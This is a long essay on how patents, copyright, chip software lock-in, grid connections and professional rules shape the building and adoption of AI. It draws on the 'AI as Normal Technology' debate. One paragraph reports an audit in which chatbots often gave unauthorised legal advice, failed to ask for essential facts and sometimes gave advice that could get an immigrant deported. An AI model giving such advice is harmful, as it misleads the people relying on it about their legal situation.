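Rules can also bring a technology into use sooner by giving people a reason to trust it. Mokyr reports that Britain took about half a century longer than it might have to accept quinine, the first effective drug against malaria, because people associated it with the Jesuits. A trusted body that tested medicines could have given doctors a better reason to accept or reject it.

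In the early 1920s, anyone in the United States could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it, and frequent crashes frightened passengers and insurers. Aviation industry leaders therefore urged Congress to pass the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the government licensed pilots, inspected aircraft and investigated accidents. Airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929. Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic, government mail contracts and better aircraft also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from the law. Established firms sometimes ask for rules to burden smaller competitors, but these firms would have gained little from a larger share of the market while passengers were too frightened to fly.

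An accident can also harm firms that had nothing to do with it. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and by 1990 Italy had closed all its reactors, although none used the Soviet design that had exploded. Because a careless firm bears only part of such a loss, its competitors have good reason to want safety rules that bind everyone.

Uncertainty about liability can stop a technology before any accident happens. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover an American nuclear reactor for at most $60 million, and manufacturers were unwilling to risk being ruined by a larger claim. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million. Electricity companies began ordering reactors in large numbers in the 1960s. The act probably sped up the adoption of nuclear power, but it did so partly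 by moving the risk of a very large accident from the companies to the public.

A rule can also end the kind of waiting that slowed NextGen. In 2010 the FAA ordered that, by 2020, aircraft in most busy airspace carry equipment that broadcasts their position. Many owners put off buying it until shortly before the deadline, which suggests they would have waited much longer without one. The order specified what the equipment had to do but let owners choose among competing products. A guild's rules on procedure instead prescribed the method of work, so a craftsman could break them even if his product was better.

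## Do intellectual property, standards and infrastructure slow the building of AI?

A company that builds large AI models needs methods, text to train on, chips and electricity. Others hold patents on some of the methods and copyright in much of the text. One firm designs most of the chips, and a grid operator has to agree to supply the power. Patents have caused little visible delay so far, but companies can wait years for electricity.

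### Many patents and few lawsuits

Patent offices granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, 83% more than three years earlier, according to *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), a release from IFI CLAIMS, which sells patent data. Growth was even faster in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counted 37,808 new patent families in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, where each family groups the filings on one invention.

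These totals depend heavily on what counts as AI. IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026) puts AI applications in 2025 at about 210,000, while WIPO found more than 435,000 AI patent families published that year. Most of the patents also apply in only one country, so they cannot stop anyone from training a model elsewhere. Inventors in China produced about three-quarters of the generative AI families of 2024 and 2025 and usually file only at home. Worldwide, about 9% of the 2025 families covered more than one jurisdiction, though some owners may still file abroad.

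Few owners of AI patents go to court. In Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026), the patent litigator Alexis Cohen counts more than 32,000 patents granted in 2025 in the class that includes machine learning, but only 53 American lawsuits that year over patents in that class. In most of the cases that ended, the parties settled, the owner gave up, or the defendant showed that the patent was invalid. Cohen expects many more suits, because litigation over smartphones also took several years to build up.

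### Who owns the transformer?

Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in June 2017. Its main component, self-attention, lets the network weigh the other words in a text when it interprets each one. Google had filed for a patent twenty days before the paper came out. The American patent, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), should last until 2038.

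The first claim of Google's patent describes a decoder, which writes a model's output, with self-attention. It never mentions an encoder network, which reads the input. The online discussion *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly* nevertheless gives a common explanation for Google's failure to monopolise language models, which is that the patent covers only models with both an encoder and a decoder, whereas OpenAI's GPT models have only a decoder. The claim does require the decoder's input to include a representation of each of the "network inputs", and lawyers could argue over whether a chatbot's prompt meets that condition. Google also applied for a separate patent on the decoder-only design, *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Goodrich and colleagues, 2020), and received it in January 2023, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Issued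 Patents All Time*.

Google could therefore plausibly have threatened its competitors with a patent suit, but it does not appear to have done so. When a Tennessee foundation sued Anthropic in July 2026, Blake Brittain of Reuters wrote that this was thought to be the first patent case against the company. If Google had enforced its patent on the transformer as Boulton and Watt enforced theirs on the separate condenser, language models might have developed much more slowly.

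Large technology companies often avoid suing one another over patents because each could sue back. In October 2024, OpenAI promised to use its patents "only" defensively. Its *Our approach to patents* (2025) lists exceptions for anyone who makes a claim against it, helps someone else do so, or harms the company or its users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) notes that OpenAI can still countersue. In *The Substance of OpenAI’s Patent Pledge?* (2024), the law professor Dennis Crouch thought the promise was so ambiguous that it might be little more than public relations.

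Fear of countersuits cannot be the whole explanation, though. IFI CLAIMS counted 1,672 AI patent applications from Google in 2025, compared with 35 from OpenAI and 8 from Anthropic, and found no patents held by xAI. A company with no patents has nothing to countersue with. Google probably had other reasons not to sue. It owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, a lawsuit could lead a court to cancel the patent, and Google was already defending itself against monopoly charges in other markets. These reasons could all change before 2038.

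### Secrecy instead of patents

The leading developers seldom patent their most valuable methods. *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), by the patent-analysis firm PatentVest, examined 69 patent families that OpenAI owned. OpenAI had filed 49 of them itself and acquired the rest along with two other companies. PatentVest concludes that the patents protect products, such as a writing tool and an agent that operates a computer, and not the design or training of OpenAI's models. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since PatentVest's own table lists six patents under training, scaling and safety. But OpenAI published some of its most influential research without patenting it, including work on training models with human feedback, and nobody can patent those published ideas now.

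OpenAI and its competitors keep much of the rest secret. American companies increasingly protect AI with trade secrets because they find patents hard to use, according to a Cornerstone Research report described in *US patent headwinds driving trade secret shift, foreign enforcement* (Ritti, 2026). Secrecy can slow follow-on innovation more than a patent does, because a competitor cannot read the secret, license it or wait for it to expire. Each laboratory may therefore have to spend money rediscovering what another has already found.

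But these secrets leak, because researchers often change employers and California, where many of them work, does not enforce agreements that forbid them to join a competitor. xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information that former xAI employees had allegedly taken with them. A judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information (Law360, *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*, 2025). Decisions like this make it harder for employers to keep their methods from spreading.

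### What American law will not protect

American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas. Under the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice*, a judge asks whether a patent is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds anything inventive. Recentive Analytics held patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and assign programmes to television stations. It sued the broadcaster Fox, but in April 2025 the Federal Circuit ruled against it, holding that patents that merely "apply established methods of machine learning to a new data environment" are invalid. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

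The Recentive ruling protects companies that use ordinary AI methods in a new industry from earlier patents on the same use. It gives developers of the methods much less protection. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025), a law firm's analysis, stresses that Recentive had not claimed any specific way to improve machine learning. The transformer patent describes a specific design, so it might well survive a similar challenge.

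### Have any patent lawsuits threatened an AI product?

One of the largest claims was over Google's own chips. Singular Computing, a small company that had applied for patents on low-precision processors in 2009, sued Google in 2019. Potter Clarkson's *Google defends its AI chips in $7 billion trial* reports that the patent office found most of the disputed patent claims invalid in 2022 but left some in force. Google settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, just before closing arguments, and kept making the chips.

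Several patent owners sued AI developers in 2026. MITII asserted four patents against OpenAI in January and lost after 119 days, according to the patent-data company PatSnap. The foundation that licenses the University of Tennessee's inventions sued Anthropic, asking for damages and an order to stop it from infringing two patents on neural networks. Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI over five patents, according to *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026).

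Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that a Texas company sued Anthropic in November over the use of attention. *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by a chatbot, dates the original patent applications to August 2015 and January 2016, before the transformer. But other researchers had published an attention mechanism for translation in September 2014, and Google's patent cites their paper. The defendants will therefore probably argue that the basic idea was already public.

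Patent owners that sell no competing chatbot need not fear a countersuit. But since a 2006 Supreme Court ruling, they have had difficulty getting products banned and usually receive only money. In 2026 a jury awarded Taction Technology $5.7 billion against Apple, the biggest patent verdict ever, but courts have reduced or overturned nearly every earlier award above $1 billion, according to Law360's *Fate Of Patent Awards Over $1B Shows Hurdles In Apple Case*.

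A court is more likely to ban a product when the patent holder and the accused company compete. In April 2026 Heartflow, which uses AI to diagnose heart disease, accused its rival Cleerly of infringing six patents. Cleerly called the allegations "baseless", according to Finnegan's *Heartflow Accuses Rival of Building Competing AI Heart Tech on Stolen Secrets* (2026). If Heartflow won, it could ask for an order against products that hospitals already use.

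No leading AI model is known to have left the market because of a patent. Smaller developers may be more exposed, since court decisions against patents in other industries mostly helped small firms. A paper listed in RePEc's *nep-ipr New Economics Papers* (2026) finds that large established companies hold most American AI patents, while ownership in China is more spread out. Lawsuit counts would not include a start-up that abandons a product after a warning letter.

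### Copyright in training data

Developers have to copy huge quantities of text to train language models. In the United States, copying without permission is legal if it counts as "fair use", which depends partly on how different the new use is and whether it harms the market for the original.

In June 2025 federal judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use. But he also found that the company had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so Anthropic could have owed more than $70 billion for the roughly 480,000 works in the case. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work. According to Brittain, a judge approved the settlement in July 2026.

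When Anthropic agreed to pay this in September 2025, its revenue was running at about $5 billion a year, so the settlement cost nearly four months' revenue. But it raised $13 billion from investors that same month, and by February 2026 its revenue had reached a rate of about $14 billion a year. It did not have to withdraw a model. Alsup's ruling also gave developers a legal alternative to pirated copies by allowing them to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. A million books at $20 each would cost $20 million, a small sum for a company of this size.

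Other courts have been less favourable to developers. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case for Meta, but only because the authors who sued had made the wrong arguments. He thought that training would often be illegal if the model's output flooded the market for the original books. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports new lawsuits by two publishers and a group of authors, who allege that the companies behind the Grok model used pirated books. The lawsuits have not stopped development. OpenAI has released many new models since The New York Times sued it in December 2023.

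Copyright has done more harm to smaller products. In 2020 Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up with an AI tool for legal research. Ross shut down in early 2021 because it could not afford the case, four years before a judge ruled on whether its copying was fair use. In October 2025 the music generator Udio settled with Universal Music and stopped letting users download their songs. A month later its competitor Suno agreed with Warner Music to replace its models with licensed ones. Song generators compete directly with the owners of their training data, and a few record companies own most of the popular recordings, so developers have fewer alternatives than with text.

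### How tightly does CUDA tie developers to Nvidia?

AI developers mostly use graphics processors, or GPUs, which do thousands of small calculations at once. In 2007 Nvidia introduced CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs, and later added libraries of fast routines for common operations. Most researchers never write CUDA themselves but use PyTorch, a free programming framework that calls Nvidia's routines. If a laboratory moves to another company's chips, each of those routines needs an equally fast and reliable replacement, and engineers have to find out why a model that trained well on the old chips fails on the new ones. Nvidia's licence also restricts the use of translation software that would let programs compiled with its tools run on other chips.

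A large developer can afford to switch to a competitor's chips. Suppose those chips are 20% cheaper for the same work, and moving the software takes a hundred engineers two years at $1 million each per year. A company that spends $10 billion on chips would spend $200 million on the move to save $2 billion. A university laboratory that spends $1 million on chips would save $200,000, less than the cost of one engineer for a year.

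The largest developers' choices fit this calculation. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, and in October 2025 it announced a plan to use up to a million TPUs. That month OpenAI agreed to use six gigawatts' worth of chips, measured by the power they consume, from AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor in GPUs. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each if both companies met certain targets. This resembles the payments that could persuade early buyers to choose technology B in Arthur's model. AMD presumably hoped that software written for OpenAI would make its chips more attractive to everyone else.

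The Chinese developer DeepSeek had more trouble. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but persistent technical problems had forced it back to Nvidia's and delayed the release. Huawei's hardware probably contributed as much to these problems as its software did. Nvidia's gross profit margin of more than 70% is similarly hard to interpret, because customers pay for fast, scarce chips as well as for compatibility. CUDA keeps many small users with Nvidia, but it has not stopped anyone from building a leading model on other chips.

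### Can AI translate the code?

AI that rewrites software for a different chip would reduce the cost of switching. Models' measured performance at writing GPU routines has improved quickly. In KernelBench, a test that Stanford researchers published in February 2025, models write fast GPU routines for 250 tasks. The best models at the time matched ordinary PyTorch in fewer than 20% of cases. In *CUDA Agent* (2026), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that its system beat PyTorch's automatic optimiser on all the tasks in the two easier groups and on 92% of those in the hardest.

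These routines were for Nvidia's chips, so they may first improve CUDA. But the model should also be able to write routines for other chips if it has good documentation and a machine to test its code on. That would help AMD and Amazon more than Nvidia, because they are missing more routines.

Google has tested AI on the task of moving software to a different type of chip. By late 2025 it had adapted about 30,000 of its internal programs to run on Arm-based processors as well as the older x86 type. Ordinary automated tools did much of the work, and often a program only needed to be recompiled. To test an AI agent, Google deliberately undid 245 changes, and the agent repaired about 30% of them without help. In a separate study of 39 software migrations, Google's engineers reported that a language model had written about three-quarters of the code changes, and they estimated that it had halved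 the time needed.

Old business software is hard to translate safely because banks and governments often run programs, in languages such as COBOL, that contain rules nobody has written down elsewhere. A translation can pass every available test and still get a rare case wrong. Investors nevertheless expect rapid change. On 23 February 2026 IBM, which earns much of its profit from the mainframes that run such programs, lost about 13% of its market value after Anthropic described how its models could help modernise COBOL programs. Cheaper translation should reduce this lock-in, but owners will still have to check the new system and run it alongside the old one for a time.

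### Waiting for electricity

A large AI data centre can use a gigawatt of power, as much as a big city. Before connecting one, a grid operator has to check that its lines and substations could supply the site when demand peaks without cutting off other customers. If they couldn't, someone must build new lines and transformers, often with permission from several authorities. Developers lengthen the queue for connections by applying at several sites when they intend to use only one. Each application takes time to study, and when one developer drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for others.

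A data centre takes two or three years to build but can wait much longer for power. In 2024 the main electricity company in northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, warned that a large new one might wait up to seven years. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that new transmission lines took four to eight years in rich countries, and that about a fifth of planned data-centre projects were at risk of delay. In Dublin, the grid operator had effectively stopped accepting new data centres several years earlier.

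Governments have started to change the rules for connecting to the grid. A Texas law of June 2025 charges large users for connection studies, which discourages speculative requests, and lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. In December 2025 American federal regulators told PJM, which runs the largest grid in the country, to write clear rules for data centres built beside power stations. Ireland now requires new data centres to provide generators or batteries that can match their demand. Britain no longer connects new power stations on a first come, first served basis and gives priority to projects that are ready to build.

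Flexible demand could shorten the wait considerably. Grids are built for a few hours of very high demand each year and have spare capacity for most of the rest. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study, estimated that existing American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts made at the busiest times. A data centre could do this by pausing a training run, moving work elsewhere or using batteries. If this estimate is roughly right, much of the wait comes from a rule that every customer must be able to draw full power at all times.

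Developers who cannot wait for a grid connection generate their own electricity. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre would earn $5 billion a year after running costs, and power from on-site gas turbines costs $50 more per megawatt-hour than grid power. The extra cost would be about $440 million a year, so the owner would much rather pay it than open two years late. In 2024 xAI built its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days and ran it partly on truck-mounted gas turbines. Local residents objected to the pollution, and the turbines led to a long dispute over permits. Turbine manufacturers now have several years of orders, so new buyers have to wait for turbines too.

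The comparison with China suggests that institutions cause part of the American delay. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States about 50. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which run only part of the time, but the difference is still large. The extra capacity has not given China the lead in AI, because its developers have had trouble getting enough advanced chips. Waiting for electricity delays individual data centres by years, but delays AI as a whole by less, because companies can build where power is available.

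### What AI does to the patent system

AI could also change how patents affect other technologies. An appeal court confirmed in 2022 that American patent law requires a human inventor. In November 2025 the US patent office withdrew its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions, and it now treats generative AI as "a tool", much like laboratory equipment (Golan, Cowles and Chaclas, 2026, *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*). A chemist who uses AI to work out his own idea can therefore still be the inventor, but nobody qualifies as the inventor if the AI came up with the whole idea.

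The patent office cannot easily tell inventions that AI made alone from those with a human inventor, so a dispute may arise only years later, when a competitor challenges the patent. This uncertainty could make investors reluctant to pay for development. Written Description (2025) points out that trade secrecy does not require a human inventor, so it may protect inventions that AI made alone. Secrecy would help with a factory process, but a drug company has to tell regulators what is in its pills. It would have to rely on separate rules that keep generic copies off the American market for about five years after approval, whoever invented the drug.

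Inventors may also lose patent rights by discussing an idea with a chatbot. Golan and colleagues argue that recent court decisions could support treating a conversation on a consumer AI service as public disclosure. American law gives inventors a year to apply for a patent after disclosing an invention, but most other countries give them no such period.

AI makes patent applications cheaper to write, which could overload examiners and make patent thickets denser. No surge is visible yet in the American totals. Applications fell by 8.6% in 2025, to 393,344, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple drops to 7th in U.S. patent rankings for 2025*, after what IFI CLAIMS's *IFI spring newsletter 2026* (2026) calls a record year. But applications usually stay secret for eighteen months, so a surge would show up late in public records. A single company can also change the totals. The Japanese investment group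 SoftBank had almost no generative AI patent families before 2025, when nearly 3,000 appeared, about 8% of that year's world total in WIPO's count. WIPO found that SoftBank had filed virtually all of them in 2023.

Drug companies worry about imitation because a drug patent has to describe the molecule, and the application normally becomes public years before the drug goes on sale. In *AI and Drug Patents*, Quinn (2026) discusses "super-fast followers", competitors that could quickly analyse a published invention and file patents on related molecules. AI could make this much easier by suggesting thousands of variants that might work the same way but fall outside the original patent. American companies also have trouble claiming all the variants in advance, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) that a company cannot patent a whole class of antibodies unless it explains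 how to make all of them.

Quinn (2026) warns in *The Patent Disclosure Trap* that AI could weaken the financial incentive to discover medicines by helping competitors develop similar drugs sooner. For example, a drug that costs 90 to develop might earn 10 a year for twelve years without competition, or 120 in total. If a similar drug arrives after three years and takes half the sales, the first earns only 75, and a company expecting this would not develop it. However, patients would benefit if the second drug were cheaper or better, and AI should also reduce the first company's research costs. The competitor must still test its own molecule in patients, which usually takes years, so it cannot reach the market as fast as it can file a patent.

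## Do institutions set the pace at which AI is put to use?

Anyone with an internet connection can try a new AI model on the day it comes out, but law firms, hospitals and schools take longer to change how they work. How much longer has long been disputed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if the models improve very quickly. Their critics think AI is too capable and too easy to use for institutions to hold it back that long.

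### Four stages, each with its own limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the progress of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and developers build products on it, such as a program that helps people write code. People then adopt the products, and eventually organisations and laws change so that people can make full use of them. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, list what slows each stage and how to measure its progress.

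| Stage | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers crowd into popular ideas | Standard tests of models |
| Products | A model can do a task, but not reliably | Trials of how much a product helps its users |
| Adoption | People need time to learn, and dangerous uses need caution | Surveys |
| Organisational change | Firms, laws and customs change slowly | Economic statistics |

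Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because a better method still has to become a reliable product. Google's AlphaZero program learned chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm, whereas self-driving cars took two decades because mistakes can kill people and developers could only expand their trials gradually. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes similar delays, because developers have to wait for failures to learn from and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

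Tests before release can also mislead. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

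Adoption can look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Organisations change even more slowly, just as factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt them. Even a model that does a profession's main task well may not replace the profession. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan points out that the profession is projected to grow for decades, and apparently not because radiologists have any known skill at which they beat AI.

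### What Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor used their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to publish a guide to their essay. Their central claim is that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI systems, so AI cannot remove those limits by improving its own design. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. They do not expect models to stop improving, so they don't count a disappointing new model as support for their view or a breakthrough as a threat to it. They also do not forecast what will happen once the world has absorbed AI far more advanced than today's.

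They write that these limits "are (and should be)" external, which mixes a forecast with a recommendation. Perhaps a hospital should test a new tool for a year before relying on it, but it may not. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman similarly reduces their essay to a prediction, that AI will not soon become general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice, that people will keep supervising it even when supervision slows them down.

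The claim that limits lie outside AI also does not establish how long they will last. Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate of decades on the history of electricity, computers and the internet. Whether AI will repeat that history depends on which limits are strong in each industry and whether more capable AI would weaken them.

### Would better AI make legal help cheaper?

The most detailed test of the argument is a report on the American legal profession. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) distinguish what lawyers produce, such as contracts and court filings, from what clients want, such as a settled dispute. AI could make the documents very cheap without making the settlement cheaper. They identify three barriers to cheaper legal services: rules about who may practise law, opponents who also have AI, and the need for human decisions.

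American states generally let anyone give general legal information but allow only licensed lawyers to apply the law to another person's situation. More than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never respond, although responding is not complicated. In New York, the non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to help defendants fill in the response form. A federal judge allowed this, but an appeal court overturned the order. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has faced lawsuits over unlicensed practice since 2011 and has had to change its business.

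These rules have done little to restrain chatbots. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) turned 65 court decisions about unlicensed advisers into test conversations and tried them on 23 chatbots released since 2023. They classed 58.4% of the responses as unauthorised practice of law, and found that it became more common over time. The companies' own policies seem to matter more than the law. In its written principles from 2023, Anthropic told its models to avoid appearing to give specific legal advice, but the 2026 version compares the model to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, released after that change, gave far more legal advice than the earlier Claude Haiku 4.5.

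More capable AI does not change the rules, but it gives people more reason to ignore them, and a service that millions rely on is hard to ban. Curl and colleagues note that this is partly how Uber and Airbnb got their businesses legalised. Better models would also weaken the main argument for the rules, which is that bad advice does harm. Lawyers who reviewed a sample of chatbot conversations for Escher and colleagues found that the chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts, and that some of their advice could get an immigrant deported. A better model could ask the right questions, but it could not by itself give its users a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. A reader of AI as Normal Technology cites a February 2026 ruling by Judge Jed Rakoff that lawyer-client privilege did not protect documents a defendant had generated with an AI tool.

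Courts could still enforce the rules against AI companies. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT practised law when it advised a claimant and drafted dozens of her court filings. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person.

Rules about who may own a law firm are harder to get round, because they apply to businesses rather than to private conversations. Arizona dropped its ownership limits, and the number of businesses authorised under its new system grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah had access to the same AI models throughout, but it tightened its rules after lawyers and commerce groups objected, and the number of authorised businesses there fell from 39 to 11. Its regulator had received only twenty complaints in total.

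Competition between lawyers can use up whatever AI saves. Suppose two companies are fighting over $100 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the legal work done on the case. If the work costs both the same, each does best to spend $25 million. If AI then cuts the cost of legal work by 90%, each does ten times as much and still spends $25 million.

Curl and colleagues think something like this happened when documents became digital. Software made it easier to search the evidence the two sides exchange before a trial, but each side could also demand more documents or overwhelm its opponent with them. In a survey of very large companies, average spending on major lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, an increase of about 40% after inflation. Curl and colleagues admit that this does not prove digital documents caused the increase.

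Better AI would not weaken this barrier, since each improvement helps a litigant only until the opponent has it too. This arms race forces lawyers to adopt AI quickly, so it does not slow adoption, but their clients gain little from it.

The result is different when one side could not previously afford a lawyer, as another reader of AI as Normal Technology objected. In the same model, if legal work costs a tenant nine times as much as it costs her landlord, she has a 10% chance of winning. If AI makes the costs equal, her chance rises to 50%. The law would be fairer, even though each side's spending would rise from 9% to 25% of the sum in dispute. Curl and his co-authors also accept that AI will probably reduce the cost of work that involves no opponent, such as writing a will.

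The last barrier is the time people need to make decisions. AI makes it cheaper to sue, and the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel predicts two to five times as much litigation. According to Escher and colleagues, people without lawyers already file over 50% more federal civil cases than the average before ChatGPT. Arbel calculates that giving the federal courts all the money now spent on civil legal aid would raise their capacity by at most 30%.

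AI could help judges work faster, and an early report suggests it has done so in Brazil. But the US Constitution probably requires human judges in federal courts, and Curl and colleagues acknowledge that their wish to keep people involved is a value judgement, which people may not always share. Many already accept privacy policies without reading them, and two companies could agree to let an AI arbitrator settle their dispute. They would give up more by insisting on a human arbitrator as the AI ones improved.

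### Can people go round their institutions?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to the original essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious organisations, whereas the most aggressive users set the pace. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool needs meetings, a contract and training sessions, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just ask ChatGPT. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

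AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Such different results suggest that the surveys asked about different things, and neither figure shows how often AI changed a patient's treatment. But Alexander is right that doctors can use AI this way without the hospital having to decide anything.

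Schools have the same difficulty. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. The bans can keep AI out of lessons, but a pupil can still get a chatbot to do his homework. Similarly, Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, but people there can still discuss their depression with an ordinary chatbot. Such rules may do more to prevent supervised use, such as a course built around an AI tutor, than private use.

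Some obstacles to adoption disappear when developers improve the product. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried one on a given day. Use rose sharply when, with GPT-5, ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically. A better default setting was enough to increase use, without users taking years to learn a new habit.

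Second Thoughts considers whether AI could do the reorganising too. Earlier technologies required firms to rearrange their work, but AI might adapt to the work as it is. Start-ups, or firms that disregard the rules, might also outcompete slower firms. This is likely where customers can leave. A new accounting firm built around AI could take clients from an old one, but a litigant cannot take a case to a faster court. Alexander expects very capable AI to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. AI could also prepare a permit application in minutes, which helps if paperwork causes the delay. It helps less if neighbours object to the project, since they can use AI to write their objections.

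Alexander also doubts that AI will always need long trials in the real world. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, he argues, so an AI that learned as efficiently would not need decades. But learning to drive is a different problem from proving that a car is safe. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles that Americans drive. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no deadlier than human drivers, its maker would need about 240 million miles without a death. A thousand cars, each driving 60,000 miles a year, would take four years, and ten thousand would take about five months. The time needed therefore depends largely on how many cars the authorities allow on the road before their safety is proven.

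### Access, use and reorganised work

The two sides often disagree about the speed of adoption because they measure different things. Alexander emphasises how many people use AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise how much those people use it and whether their organisations have changed as a result.

Access to AI has spread fast, with more than a billion people using it four years after ChatGPT appeared, but regular use at work has grown more slowly. In a Gallup survey in the third quarter of 2025, 45% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 10% used it every day.

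Sales give a better idea of how much people use AI, and they have grown much faster than most forecasters expected. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). In *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone's had been too low. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

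The mathematics score measures methods, so it is not evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The revenue is some evidence against it, because customers would not pay so much for something they hardly used. But $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, and revenue measures what customers spent rather than what they gained.

Software is a good place to look for gains from AI, because programmers took it up early and few rules restrict them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If coding were a little over a third of the work behind a release, and nothing else sped up, a 180% gain in coding would raise releases by about 30%. A 30% gain is still large, since American output per hour usually takes more than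 a decade to grow that much. But releases add little to the economy if few people download them.

Executives describe a similar gap in other industries. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports that one executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had got for it. A workplace consultant told her that employees at almost every company report gains that do not show up in its results. Some banks are holding back because they might be liable if an AI agent bought something a customer did not want. In the filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic lists resistance to change within organisations as an obstacle to its growth.

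These remarks are weak evidence on their own, because consultants profit when firms believe they must reorganise, and a company that sells shares has to warn investors about risks. But Peck also cites the economist Torsten Slok, who found that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, but called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

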